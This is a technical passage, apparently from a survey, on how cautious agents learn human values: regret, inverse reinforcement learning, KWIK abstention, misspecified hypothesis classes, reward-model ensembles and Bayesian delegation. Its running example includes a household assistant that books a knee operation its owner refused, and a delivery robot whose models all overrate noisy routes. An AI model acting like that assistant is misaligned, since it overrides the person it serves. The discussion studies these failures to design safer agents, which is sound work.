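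Their method uses the *pairwise max regret* of a plan f compared with a plan g, which is the most an agent could lose by choosing f instead of g under any feasible reward function. A plan passes the default test exactly when its pairwise max regret compared with the default is zero or less.

Regan and Boutilier choose the plan with the smallest *maximum regret*, rather than using this as a condition for acting. A plan's maximum regret is the most the agent could lose by choosing it instead of one of the alternatives. They consider *maximin*, which chooses the plan with the best worst-case value, too conservative. The choice of criterion matters in the garden example. The figures below compare the default, the small plan and the large plan before the owner has answered any questions.

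| Plan | Regret if v = 0 | Regret if v = −5 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| Small | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Large | 0 | 55 | 55 |

Minimising maximum regret selects the large plan, which the default test would refer to the owner, while maximin selects the small one. Regret counts 90 missed deliveries as a loss of 90, the same as 90 units of harm done by the robot. That is reasonable for a user who wants good service and can tolerate an occasional bad result, but it gives no special protection to the status quo.

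Regret can also help an agent choose questions. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) look for good plans without making users specify their rewards in full. The agent finds the plan with the smallest maximum regret and asks about the rewards that matter for it. When the maximum regret reaches zero, the plan is optimal under every reward function still possible. Regan and Boutilier report that in their experiments this happened after users had revealed very little about their rewards. So the best-plan test can succeed long before the version space shrinks to a single hypothesis, provided the agent asks the right questions.

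Without such questions, the test quickly becomes very hard to pass. Regan and Boutilier call a plan *nondominated* if it is optimal for at least one feasible reward function. They counted the nondominated plans in randomly generated problems with 64 states.

| Unknown reward parameters | Average number of nondominated plans |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 |
| 6 | 760 |
| 8 | 6,116 |

With eight parameters, finding all these plans took more than 22 hours on average. The number of states mattered much less. When the reward depended on only two attributes, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average number of plans from 3.5 to 11.3.

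Regan and Boutilier found that a small selection of the thousands of nondominated plans was enough to approximate the minimum regret very closely, so many of the plans must be nearly interchangeable. An agent that requires one plan to be best under every hypothesis would therefore ask about many differences that hardly matter. In a later paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, they adjust the selection as the user answers questions, because the complete set is generally too large to use.

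### Learning from a sequence of tasks

An owner may find it easier to show what she wants than to answer questions about rewards. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that performs many different tasks for the same person and learns from her demonstrations. The reward in each task has a known part specific to that task, such as a reward for parking a car, and an unknown part, θ, that stays the same across tasks. θ covers the person's general concerns, such as courtesy to other drivers. A car that considered only the known part might block other cars in when it parks.

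The agent can never identify θ from one task, because infinitely many reward functions would lead to the same behaviour in it. This does no harm if the same task repeats, since the agent can copy the demonstration. In a new task, however, different plans may be optimal under these reward functions.

The agent learns fastest if it can design the tasks itself. Amin and colleagues construct a task in which the person can stay in her current state or leave for a reference state whose reward is zero. The agent adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. If she stays despite a penalty of 0.5, the state must be worth at least 0.5 to her. The agent can then try 0.75, halving the range of possible values each time. One demonstration shows what she would do in every state, so the agent can run this search for all states at once. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine every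 reward to within 0.01, however many states there are.

In the other setting, the tasks can arrive in any order, including the worst one for the agent. The agent proposes a plan for each task. If the plan falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates what she would have done. The agent keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in the space of possible weights, that always contains the true θ, and it plans as if the centre were θ. Each surprise shows that θ lies in one half of the ellipsoid, so the agent discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left.

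For d unknown weights between −1 and 1, the agent makes at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes. With ten weights and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 1,065. Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case every algorithm makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d log(1/ε), so the advantage of choosing one's own tasks is real. The bound rises further if the person demonstrates only a single run instead of a complete plan. She then has to start from the situation in which the agent went wrong, because a run from the beginning might never reach it. The agent has to combine many such runs before it can safely discard half of the ellipsoid, so the bound becomes roughly proportional to d²/ε².

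Like the unanimity rule, the method starts from a set of hypotheses that includes the truth, but its agent acts without waiting for them to agree. An agent that asked whenever its hypotheses disagreed could need far more help. The number of questions would have no upper limit because, as with continuous spending limits, the tasks could arrive in an order in which each answer rules out very few hypotheses.

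### An owner who wants the opposite

Amin and colleagues assume that the person acts optimally for her own values. People often do not, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show what happens without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which includes all her skills, habits and biases and turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p.

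Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some possible planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. For example, one possible planner ignores the reward function and simply produces the observed behaviour. Watching the person for longer does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

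One of these alternative explanations reverses all of her values. Suppose the owner always accepts one unit of damage in exchange for ten deliveries. She may be a rational person who values deliveries, or an anti-rational person who hates deliveries and always chooses what is worst for her. If p is the rational planner and −p the anti-rational one, then p with reward R produces the same behaviour as −p with reward −R.

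The second explanation is about as simple as the first in any reasonable programming language, so an observer can't exclude it for seeming contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and turning one explanation into the other takes only two minus signs. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person values nothing and follows a fixed routine. Another is that her only value is to do exactly what she does.

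The realistic explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to describe human biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect was for each product, and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue this informally and state the conclusion only as a conjecture. The symmetry between R and −R does not depend on that conjecture.

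The symmetry prevents an agent that follows the unanimity rule from doing anything useful. If the version space contains −w whenever it contains w, a plan that is better than the default under one hypothesis is worse under its opposite, so only plans that are exactly as good as the default under every hypothesis pass the default test. Asking the owner does not help either if the agent treats her answers as more behaviour to explain, because an anti-rational owner would say "yes" to a plan she hated.

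Other decision rules have the same problem. If an agent gives R and −R equal probability, every plan has an average value of zero. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that if every reward function remains possible, any plan has at least half of the greatest possible regret under some of them. Suppose there are two plans, worth 1 and −1 under R and the reverse under −R. An agent that picks the wrong plan gets 2 less than it would have with the better one, and an agent that tosses a coin gets 1 less on average under either reward function. It cannot do better without some information about which reward function is right.

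### Trusted answers and assumptions about rationality

People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and do not come from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and say that their result is no reason for despair. An artificial agent would also need some of these assumptions.

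One option is to trust what people say about value. In Taylor's cancer example, the system takes the programmer's "no" as the correct verdict on killing everyone, not as an action with many possible explanations. The KWIK protocol builds in the same assumption. In the garden, a single trusted statement that ten deliveries are worth one unit of damage rules out any hypothesis under which that trade is bad. It therefore rules out the reversed version of every hypothesis that strictly favours the trade.

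The assumption can fail in ways that repeating the question does not correct. Armstrong and Mindermann mention research in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values. A learner can reduce random errors by averaging many answers, but a bias shared by every answer will remain in the average.

The other option is to assume something about how people act. Amin and colleagues assume that demonstrations are optimal, which rules out an anti-rational owner. A weaker and more common assumption is *noisy rationality*, under which people may choose any action but choose better ones more often. This allows for occasional slips, but not for an error that someone makes repeatedly. If the owner keeps forgetting that a route crosses her favourite flower bed, a learner that assumes noisy rationality will infer from her choices that she does not mind.

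A designer could allow for particular biases, or let the learner start by assuming that people are noisily rational and adjust that model to fit the behavior it observes. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the second approach a promising first attempt. Allowing for more explanations enlarges the hypothesis class, which makes unanimity harder to reach, but they warn that an agent with a wrong model of human rewards can make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

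### How much a designer has to convey

An agent may need an enormous number of answers, even if they are perfectly reliable. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a lower bound, under certain conditions, on how much information about a designer's preferences an agent needs to pursue an objective safely. The designer's true reward function gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. The agent receives a substitute reward function, which the designer fixes in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and carries out the plan that scores highest under the substitute.

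Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two benchmarks. The first is an agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's preferences, such as a robot with an untrained control system, which would probably fall over and lie on the floor. The second is a highly capable agent that pursues an arbitrary objective. They expect the second agent to do far worse, because it might rearrange the world for a purpose nobody shares. They call a result catastrophic if its expected value is below some threshold V† that lies between the expected values of the two benchmarks.

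The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the range of results the agent can bring about is independent of the designer's preferences. If the agent reaches the threshold, the substitute must contain at least

(1/p) × [V† log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about the true reward function. Here q is the average value achieved by pursuing an arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation. The number p measures how likely a fully informed agent is to be able to produce a given outcome, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome is easiest to produce.

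The bracketed expression reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because the agent may be unable to achieve that outcome. The designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to cover a long list of alternatives.

Suppose V† = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p is one in a million. The brackets then come to 2.3 bits and the bound to 2.3 million bits. An owner who conveyed her values through yes-or-no answers would have to give at least 2.3 million of them before the agent started work, though storing the same information would take only about 290 kilobytes. Whether the requirement is prohibitive depends on p and q, which nobody has measured for a real system. Marklund and colleagues discuss an agent that maintains software, where an outcome is the complete future record of requests, data and logs. They suggest, as an illustration rather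 than an estimate from data, that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which means that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. The classes with a single exception, which force a KWIK learner to ask about almost every case, are similar. Weighted sums are at the opposite extreme, since an owner could convey 100 unknown weights to ten binary digits each in 1,000 bits, and these would determine the value of every plan. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes form known groups, with one reward for each group and independent rewards between groups. They argue that the bound can remain just as large, because outcomes in the same group may tend to be possible or impossible together. But this version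 still excludes weights that apply across all the groups. The theorem shows how much an agent would have to learn if human values had little structure, but it doesn't establish how much structure they have.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities can help. They consider an agent that balances its score under the substitute against staying close to the best plans it could have chosen without any information. If those plans differ in how well they really turn out, then for any amount of information above zero, there is some substitute and some degree of restraint with which the agent does better on average than it would with no information. The robot that could find only two routes through the garden benefited from a similar limit. The theorem does not show how to find the right degree of restraint, and the improvement may be tiny.

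Both results concern an objective that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. An agent that can ask later needs no answers about outcomes that turn out to be impossible. Marklund and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a simplified case in which the outcomes fall into 1/p groups and only one group is possible. The designer has to provide information about every group, a million in the example above. If the agent could first find out which group was possible and then ask, the lower bound for that group alone would be 2.3 bits. Marklund and colleagues suggest that agents could ask about uncertain outcomes in this way, but leave open when doing so would prevent a catastrophe, as a question for future work.

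## When the true values are not among the hypotheses

An agent that follows the unanimity rule can tell that it is uncertain because its hypotheses disagree. If they are all wrong about a case in the same way, they agree, and the agent acts without asking.

### An operation the owner refused

After the owner said no to cigarettes and yes to a gym membership, the household assistant had only one hypothesis left, h2, "protect the owner's health". Suppose the owner's real rule is "protect my health unless I have refused", which was never in the class. Under that rule, she rejects the cigarettes because they are unhealthy and accepts the gym membership because she has not refused it, so both answers also fit h2. Later, she declines a knee operation that a surgeon recommends. The assistant books it without asking, because the operation fits h2 and no other hypothesis remains to disagree.

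The unanimity rule is safe only because the true function stays in the version space. If it was never there, the surviving hypotheses can all agree and still be wrong.

The assistant asks at most |H| − 1 questions whatever the owner values, so it stops asking within the same limit even if every hypothesis in H is badly wrong.

A different order of cases would have produced a different error. If the operation had come up first, h2 would have given yes, while h1 (do what the owner asks) and h3 (save her money) would have given no. The assistant would have asked, heard "no" and dropped h2, although h2 is right about everything except refusals. The cigarettes would then have removed h1. With only h3 left, the assistant would have turned down the gym membership and every other expensive thing that was good for her. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) describes this weakness as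 brittleness. A single mishap, such as a modelling failure, can exclude the best hypothesis from the version space forever, and the damage is hard to correct.

### Errors the learner can notice

Sometimes a learner can tell that its hypothesis class is wrong. In the enumeration algorithm of Li and colleagues, an empty version space shows this. On the heating dial, the distance theory predicted a discomfort of 3 at setting 1, and the linear theory predicted 5/3. If the owner had answered 5, because she minds cold far more than heat, she would have refuted both theories.

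With yes-or-no verdicts, a KWIK learner never rules out all its hypotheses. It receives an answer only after it abstains, and it abstains only when its remaining hypotheses disagree, so either answer fits at least one of them. The household assistant could ask its two questions of any owner, however strange her values, and would always finish with a hypothesis that fitted everything she had told it.

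The KWIK learner for weighted sums has the same problem. Suppose the owner values each delivery at 1, each unit of garden damage at −1 and each unit of noise at −2, but noise is not on the assistant's list of features. The assistant knows the value of a delivery and asks the owner to rate a route with ten deliveries and two units of damage. The route also makes two units of noise, so she rates it at 4, and the assistant infers that a unit of damage is worth −3. It then considers a plan with 50 deliveries, 5 units of damage and 40 of noise. The assistant calculates that the plan is worth 50 − 15 = 35, but its value to the owner is 50 − 5 − 80 = −35.

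Further questions would not reveal the mistake. This learner asks only about feature vectors that are not linear combinations of earlier ones, and whatever ratings it receives for them, some set of weights fits them all. So no answer can empty the version space unless the designer has limited the weights in advance.

Averaging over hypotheses instead of requiring unanimity does not solve the problem either. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022) analyses two agents that start with mistaken beliefs and learn a weighted sum of features. The first agent's initial beliefs about the weights are centred on the wrong numbers, and its extra error falls rapidly to zero as data arrive. The second agent's model omits a feature, and some of its error remains however much data it receives.

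### Evidence that never reaches the learner

A wrong action often has visible consequences, but a KWIK learner may not receive feedback about them. *Large-Scale Bandit Problems and KWIK Learning* (Abernethy, Amin and colleagues, 2013) builds a KWIK learner into an agent that repeatedly chooses from a very large set of actions, such as which advertisement to show each website visitor. In each round, a search routine proposes actions and the learner estimates the payoff of each. If the learner outputs ⊥ for a proposed action, the agent takes that action and passes the payoff to the learner. Otherwise, the agent takes the action that the routine finally selects, and the learner does not receive the payoff.

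For payoffs between 0 and 1, the agent's average shortfall from the best possible choice over T rounds is at most

B/T + ε + δ,

where B is the learner's KWIK bound. With B = 1,000, T = 100,000 and ε and δ both 0.01, this comes to 0.03. The proof assumes that the true payoff function is in the class. If it is not, the agent may choose badly in every round. It sees the poor payoffs, since it observes one after every action, but it passes a payoff to the learner only after ⊥. The component that made the wrong estimates therefore never receives the evidence against them.

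In the formal protocol this omission does no harm, because an inaccurate prediction ends the run. A household assistant keeps working after a mistake, and may book the next operation as well. A designer could let the learner see the results of its predictions. The owner's complaint about the knee operation would then contradict h2 and leave the version space empty. This would tell the assistant that something was missing from its hypothesis class, but only after it had made the booking, and it still would not know what was missing.

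The assistant could also ask the owner about a random sample of the decisions on which its hypotheses agree. If it checks each one with probability r, it will on average act wrongly (1 − r)/r times before it checks a decision on which they are all wrong, which is 19 times when r is 5 per cent. This average is the same whether such decisions make up half of all cases or one in a million, though rarer errors take longer to find. Spot checks therefore suit purchases that the owner can return better than medical operations, since checking 5 per cent of decisions would miss a single unwanted operation 95 per cent of the time.

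### Settling for the best hypothesis in the class

Learning theory has a standard setting that does not assume realizability, called the *agnostic* setting. Here theorists compare the learner with the best hypothesis in its class instead of asking whether it is right. The learner's *regret* is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those the best hypothesis makes.

The weaker goal is still hard to reach. The four spending limits discussed earlier have Littlestone dimension 2, so a learner that always has to predict makes at most two mistakes if one of the limits is correct. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2023) calls the assumption that the truth is in the class rather strong. Without that assumption, expected errors can grow in proportion to √(T·d) over T rounds for a class of Littlestone dimension d, so no fixed bound on errors holds for every T. For d = 2 and T = 10,000, √(T·d)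 is about 141.

Low regret also doesn't ensure safety. In the household example, h2 is the best hypothesis available, and a learner that does nearly as well as h2 will book nearly all the operations that h2 would. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) studies a version of the same goal in reinforcement learning, which is to find the best policy in a given class with no guarantee that the class contains an optimal one. The best policy in the class will still ignore refusals if every policy in the class does.

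Penalizing mistakes much more heavily does not fix the comparison with the best expert. *Online Learning with Abstention* (Cortes et al., 2017) assigns a loss to both mistakes and abstentions, and does not assume that any expert is always right. It describes KWIK as the special case in which a mistake has infinite loss and an abstention has finite loss, provided the learner sees every answer. But if even the best expert makes one mistake, its loss is infinite, so a guarantee that the learner will do almost as well is worthless.

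Abernethy and colleagues found another limitation when they asked whether their agent could use an ordinary low-regret learner in place of the KWIK learner. They proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, it cannot in general. For some class of payoff functions, an efficient learner can predict with low regret on any sequence of cases, and an agent that knows the payoffs for a fixed situation can easily find a good action. But no efficient algorithm chooses well for that class as the situation changes. A learner can predict well on average and still not help the agent choose the action that matters, because it cannot indicate which of its estimates are accurate.

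### Small errors everywhere

Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, tried to keep this ability to separate sound estimates from unsound ones. Their agnostic version of KWIK allows for a nonzero approximation error between the hypothesis class and the truth. They show that, as in the original framework, an efficient learner leads to an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm. However, learning can be substantially slower, even on simple problems.

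It helps to work through what an approximation error does. Suppose some hypothesis in the class lies within κ of the truth on every case, though none is exactly right. For a finite class and exact answers, a modified enumeration algorithm can cope:

1. The learner keeps every hypothesis that has been within κ of each answer so far, so it never discards the good one.
2. If the remaining predictions for a new case span at most 2κ, it predicts the midpoint. The good hypothesis is within κ of the midpoint and within κ of the truth, so the prediction is off by at most 2κ.
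3. If they span more than 2κ, it abstains. The answer cannot lie within κ of both the highest and the lowest prediction, so at least one hypothesis goes.

The learner still abstains at most |H| − 1 times, and the approximation error has only doubled.

An infinite class can require an unlimited number of questions, even with a single unknown weight. Suppose the owner's rating of garden damage is proportional to the amount of damage, to within κ. If it were exactly proportional, one question would be enough. But if she rates an amount x at zero, the weight could be anything from −κ/x to κ/x. Her rating of any larger amount x′ could then be as far as κ(1 + x′/x) from zero in either direction. This is more than 2κ, so a learner that has to be right to within 2κ must ask again. If the amounts keep increasing and she keeps answering zero, the learner has to ask every time.

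If the allowed error is raised slightly, to 3κ, the learner has to ask again only when the amount is more than double the largest amount it has asked about. For amounts between 1 and 1,000 units, it asks at most ten questions. Whether a slightly wrong class is workable therefore depends on how much error the designer can accept beyond the error already in the class.

Learners that choose which cases to ask about face a similar condition. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives them an algorithm that does not require knowing κ, the largest gap between the truth and the best function in the learner's class. The algorithm's guarantee holds only if κ is no larger than the learner's target accuracy. Somebody must already have chosen a good enough class, and the algorithm cannot confirm that they did.

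### A few large errors

On most cases h2 matches the owner's rule exactly, but on refusals it gives the opposite verdict, so a small κ is the wrong description of the household assistant. Zhang and Chaudhuri studied errors of this type. Their *l-bias assumption* is that the owner's answers come from a function that differs from some hypothesis in the class on at most l cases. If the owner will refuse three beneficial treatments in her life, her rule differs from h2 on those three cases and satisfies the assumption with l = 3.

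They proved that for some finite class, every learner that abstains only finitely often makes at least l mistakes in the worst case. The proof uses a class with a single hypothesis, which always answers "yes", and an endless supply of new cases. When the learner abstains, an adversary answers "yes". If the learner predicts yes, the adversary answers "no", which uses up one of the l exceptions. If it predicts no, the adversary answers "yes", and the learner has made a mistake without using up an exception. After fewer than l mistakes, at least one exception is still available, so a learner that must avoid another mistake has to abstain on every new case.

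For infinite classes the minimum can be higher. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that for some class of Littlestone dimension d, a learner that abstains finitely often must make at least l + d mistakes. For example, if each hypothesis in the class allows an action in all but at most two situations, then d = 2. If the owner's rule differs from one of these hypotheses on up to three further cases (l = 3), it may have five exceptions, and the learner may have to violate all five. Zhang and Chaudhuri obtain the same minimum for a learner that chooses randomly between acting and asking, when each wrong verdict is counted in proportion to its probability.

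They also have a positive result. The learner can enlarge its class by adding every version of each hypothesis with up to l exceptions. The enlarged class contains the truth, so their optimal algorithm for the realizable case applies. If the original class is finite and the learner may make k mistakes, with k at least l, the total number of mistakes and abstentions is at most

e(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k + 1 − l)),

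where e is about 2.718. For a million hypotheses and l = 3, this gives:

| Mistakes allowed (k) | Most mistakes and abstentions combined |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | no finite limit |
| 3 | about 10.9 million |
| 4 | about 13,600 |
| 5 | about 1,630 |
| 8 | about 245 |

(The first row assumes that new cases never run out.)

With the assistant's three hypotheses and a single exception, allowing one mistake limits the number of questions to 16. If no mistakes are allowed, there is no limit. The assistant can either ask about every new case indefinitely or accept that it may one day make a serious mistake. The guarantee does not indicate which case it will get wrong, so the mistake could involve a box of cereal or an operation.

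Like the earlier learners with a mistake budget, this one needs the right answer in every round. The designer also has to supply l, but an owner who does not know how many exceptions her values contain cannot provide that number. If the designer sets l too low, the true values are again missing from the hypotheses.

### When contradictory answers are normal

People's answers are noisy, so even an answer that contradicts every hypothesis, the clearest sign that the hypothesis class is wrong, may be only a careless mistake by the owner. The assistant then has to look at how often its hypotheses fail.

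Suppose the assistant knows that about one in ten of the owner's answers is a slip, and that slips are independent. Over 100 answers, the correct hypothesis should disagree with about ten. If the best-fitting hypothesis disagrees with 40, any correct hypothesis in the class would also disagree with at least 40. By the Hoeffding bound, the chance of that is at most e^(−18), or less than one in 60 million. The assistant can then conclude that none of its hypotheses describes the owner, and stop acting on them.

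Rare exceptions are much harder to find this way. Suppose h2 is wrong only about refusals, which make up two per cent of the questions. If one answer in ten is a slip, h2 will disagree with 11.6 per cent of the answers instead of 10 per cent. By the same bound, it takes about 5,900 answers before an excess of that size has less than a five per cent chance of being luck. A value that matters only on unusual occasions, such as the refusal of an operation, can therefore stay hidden in the noise for years.

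The test also relies on the assumed rate of slips. An assistant that estimates this rate from the same answers may decide that the owner is careless when its class of hypotheses is too small. If it attributes her "no" about the operation to a slip, it will ignore the one answer that could have corrected it. A designer can reduce this danger by having the assistant repeat a question whose answer produced a contradiction before it acts, because a slip, unlike a real refusal, will usually disappear on repetition.

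### Several models in place of a version space

*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* notes a more basic difficulty for designers who use neural networks, which is that maintaining a version space appears intractable for neural networks and decision trees. Taylor and colleagues write that neural networks are also notoriously overconfident, so a single trained network does not reliably show where it should be unsure. They mention a technique from Gal and Ghahramani that may help. It treats dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, as an approximation to certain probabilistic models.

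A common substitute for the version space is an *ensemble*. The designer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. For values, each network would be a *reward model*, which predicts how a person would rate an outcome. The agent could act when all the models rate a plan highly and ask when they differ.

An ensemble is a sample from the networks that fit the data, so it can miss the true hypothesis even if the class contains it. Suppose one in ten of the networks that training might produce would classify an American tank in sunshine correctly, while the rest have learned to go by brightness. If each training run is an independent draw, the probability that all the networks in an ensemble of five are wrong about this tank is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Reducing that to below one per cent would take 44 networks.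 If training favours simple rules so strongly that only one network in a thousand learns the shapes of tanks, it would take about 4,600.

Assuming that errors are independent often makes an ensemble look more reliable than it is. If five models each misjudged one case in ten, and their errors were unrelated, they would all be wrong together once in 100,000 cases. But models that learn from the same ratings also share the gaps in those ratings. If nobody who rated the delivery routes heard the noise, none of the models will take it into account. If five per cent of cases involve such a gap, the models will all be wrong together on about five per cent of cases, however many models there are.

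An agent that searches for highly rated plans makes this worse, because it does not meet cases at their natural rate. Taking the lowest of the five ratings for each plan protects it against plans that only some of the models overrate. Plans that all five overrate still pass this check, and among a large number of plans, these are likely to score best. The delivery robot would tend to choose noisy routes because none of its models gives a route a lower rating for being noisy.

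More training runs help with differences due to chance. Gaps that all the models share call for different data or different kinds of model, such as ratings from neighbours who can hear the robot, or a model that uses a separate list of features. The safety of a unanimous verdict depends on at least one model getting the case right, and these changes make that more likely.

### How rich the class has to be

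Adding one hypothesis, h4 ("protect the owner's health unless she has refused"), to the household assistant's class would have prevented the booking. h4 fits the owner's answers about cigarettes and the gym, so it would have stayed in the version space with h2. Because h2 and h4 disagree about the operation, the assistant would have asked her one more question about it, for a total of three.

A richer hypothesis class is attractive because the owner's verdicts, whatever they are, follow some function of the circumstances, and a large enough class contains that function. The designer then no longer has to foresee that refusals matter. The most extreme version of this approach is an agent that gives some prior probability to every computable hypothesis.

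If the class contains every possible function from situations to verdicts, the assistant cannot generalise. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 1,048,576 situations, and the class is sure to include the owner's function, provided her verdict depends only on those features. But an assistant that must always be right can then do no better than ask about every situation and memorise the answers, because for any situation it has not yet asked about, half of the functions that fit its data give yes and half give no. Including every function guarantees that the class contains the true one, but only by making no assumption about how one situation bears on another, and the assistant would need such an assumption to generalise.

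Even a class of all functions can exclude the true values if the descriptions of the cases omit something relevant. Suppose the assistant describes each decision by whether the owner requested it, whether it is healthy and whether it is cheap. The gym membership and the knee operation are both unrequested, healthy and expensive. An assistant that had memorised her "yes" to the gym would apply it to the operation too, because any function of these three features gives the same answer for both.

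Between these extremes are rich but structured classes, for which KWIK guarantees are hard to prove, according to Arbital. Taylor and colleagues think that assuming the truth lies in a very simple class is far too strong in the general case. The classes with the most useful guarantees are therefore among those least likely to contain a full account of what a person values.

But a cautious agent may not need full realizability. A unanimous verdict is correct whenever at least one hypothesis is right about that case, and it can be a different hypothesis each time. Suppose an assistant starts with the original h1, h2 and h3 and never discards any of them. It asks about the operation, because h1 and h3 give no. It never acts wrongly on a unanimous verdict, even though none of the three is the owner's rule and two of them are wrong about purchases the assistant has already asked about. If all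 three give yes, the action is healthy and the owner has asked for it, so she has not refused it. If all three give no, the action is unhealthy, and her rule also gives no.

Discarding hypotheses keeps the number of questions down, so this assistant's safety takes up more of the owner's time. It can remember her answers and avoid repeating questions, but it has to ask about every new purchase that is good for her and expensive, for as long as it works for her. A designer could compromise by letting the assistant discard ordinary hypotheses but permanently keep a few crude ones, such as "never do what she has refused". These would block few everyday purchases. But the designer has to think of them beforehand, and they don't protect an owner whose unusual values concern something nobody listed.

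## Agreement among the most probable hypotheses, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, several researchers have designed agents that give each value hypothesis a probability, update it as evidence arrives, and consider only the hypotheses that remain probable enough. This is a compromise between dropping a hypothesis after one contradictory answer and never dropping any. An assistant that does the first can lose the right hypothesis to a careless reply, while one that does the second has to keep asking questions for as long as it works.

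### From consistent hypotheses to probable ones

This kind of change is necessary when answers are noisy. Suppose the owner approves of a takeaway dinner nine times in ten under one hypothesis and three times in ten under another. No record of yeses and noes can rule out either hypothesis, so the two will always disagree. Infinite hypothesis classes can cause the same problem even when answers are exact, as in the earlier example of rules with rare exceptions.

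The Bayesian remedy starts with a *prior weight* w(h) for each hypothesis, and these weights add up to 1. After data D arrive, the *posterior* probability of h is

w(h | D) = w(h) P(D | h) / [sum over all h′ of w(h′) P(D | h′)],

where P(D | h) is the probability of the data under h. If the two takeaway hypotheses start out equal, a "yes" raises the first to 0.75, while a "no" lowers it to 0.125. The agent consults only the hypotheses whose posterior passes some threshold.

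Bad luck can push the true hypothesis below the threshold, but *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) bounds this risk. The argument uses 1 divided by the posterior of the true hypothesis, which never rises on average. In the takeaway example this number starts at 2. If the first hypothesis is true, the number falls to 4/3 with probability 0.9 and jumps to 8 with probability 0.1, so its average is still 2. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price that nobody can expect to rise. If the price had more than one chance in twenty of ever reaching twenty times its starting value, a buyer could make money on average by holding the share until it did. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior weight. With δ = 0.05, a true hypothesis with a prior weight of 0.01 has at least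 a 95 per cent chance of staying above 0.0005 forever, in whatever order the cases arrive.

Realizability now requires the truth to have a prior weight above zero. An infinite class can meet this requirement if the weights shrink fast enough. A *universal prior* gives every computer program of n bits a weight of about 2^(−n), so every computable truth has some weight and the designer no longer has to guess the right class. But that weight may be tiny. If the truth takes 100 bits to write down, the agent must consult every hypothesis with a posterior above about 4 × 10^(−32) to get a 95 per cent guarantee.

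The threshold also changes the problem of single exceptions. Suppose the plain rule "always permitted" has a prior weight of ½, and a million variants, each with one exception, share the other half equally. An agent that ignores hypotheses with a weight below one in a thousand acts every time without asking. If one of the variants is true, the agent will make the mistake that the unanimity rule is meant to prevent. To keep the guarantee for the variants, the agent must set its threshold below one in two million, and then it has to ask about every situation again. The threshold lets the designer decide which hypotheses are too improbable to justify a question, but the trade-off between questions and mistakes remains.

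Most agents built on this idea use hypotheses about how the world works or how a mentor behaves, not about what people value.

### Asking when the mentor might never do it

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, studies traps, which are states that permanently reduce the reward an agent can get. As Brafman and Tennenholtz had recognised, an agent without prior knowledge cannot be expected to avoid traps, since an action that is safe in one environment may lead to a trap in another. Kosoy points out that most learning algorithms with guarantees either assume that traps don't exist or treat falling into them as an acceptable part of training.

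Each of her hypotheses pairs a description of how the environment responds to actions with a description of how a mentor behaves. The agent knows the reward for every state, so it has no uncertainty about values. Under every hypothesis, the mentor never steps into a trap, and in each state it has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is best in the long run.

1. At the start of each period, it draws one hypothesis at random according to the posterior probabilities and adopts the best plan under that hypothesis.
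2. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis gives the mentor zero probability of taking this action here.
3. If none does, it acts. Otherwise it outputs ⊥, and the mentor acts in its place.
4. It updates the probabilities and permanently discards every hypothesis that falls below a threshold η.

If the true hypothesis is among those remaining, any action that passes the check is one the mentor might take. Since the mentor never enters a trap, such an action avoids traps even if the remaining hypotheses disagree about where they are.

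Every delegation also gives the agent information, because hypotheses with a combined probability of at least η had ruled out an action that others allow. With N equally weighted hypotheses, the expected number of delegations is therefore of order (ln N)/(ηε). The chance of discarding the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1). For N = 100, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.0001, that chance is below one per cent, and the number of delegations is about 460,000, up to a constant factor. Raising the threshold η would reduce the number of delegations but increase the risk of discarding the true hypothesis.

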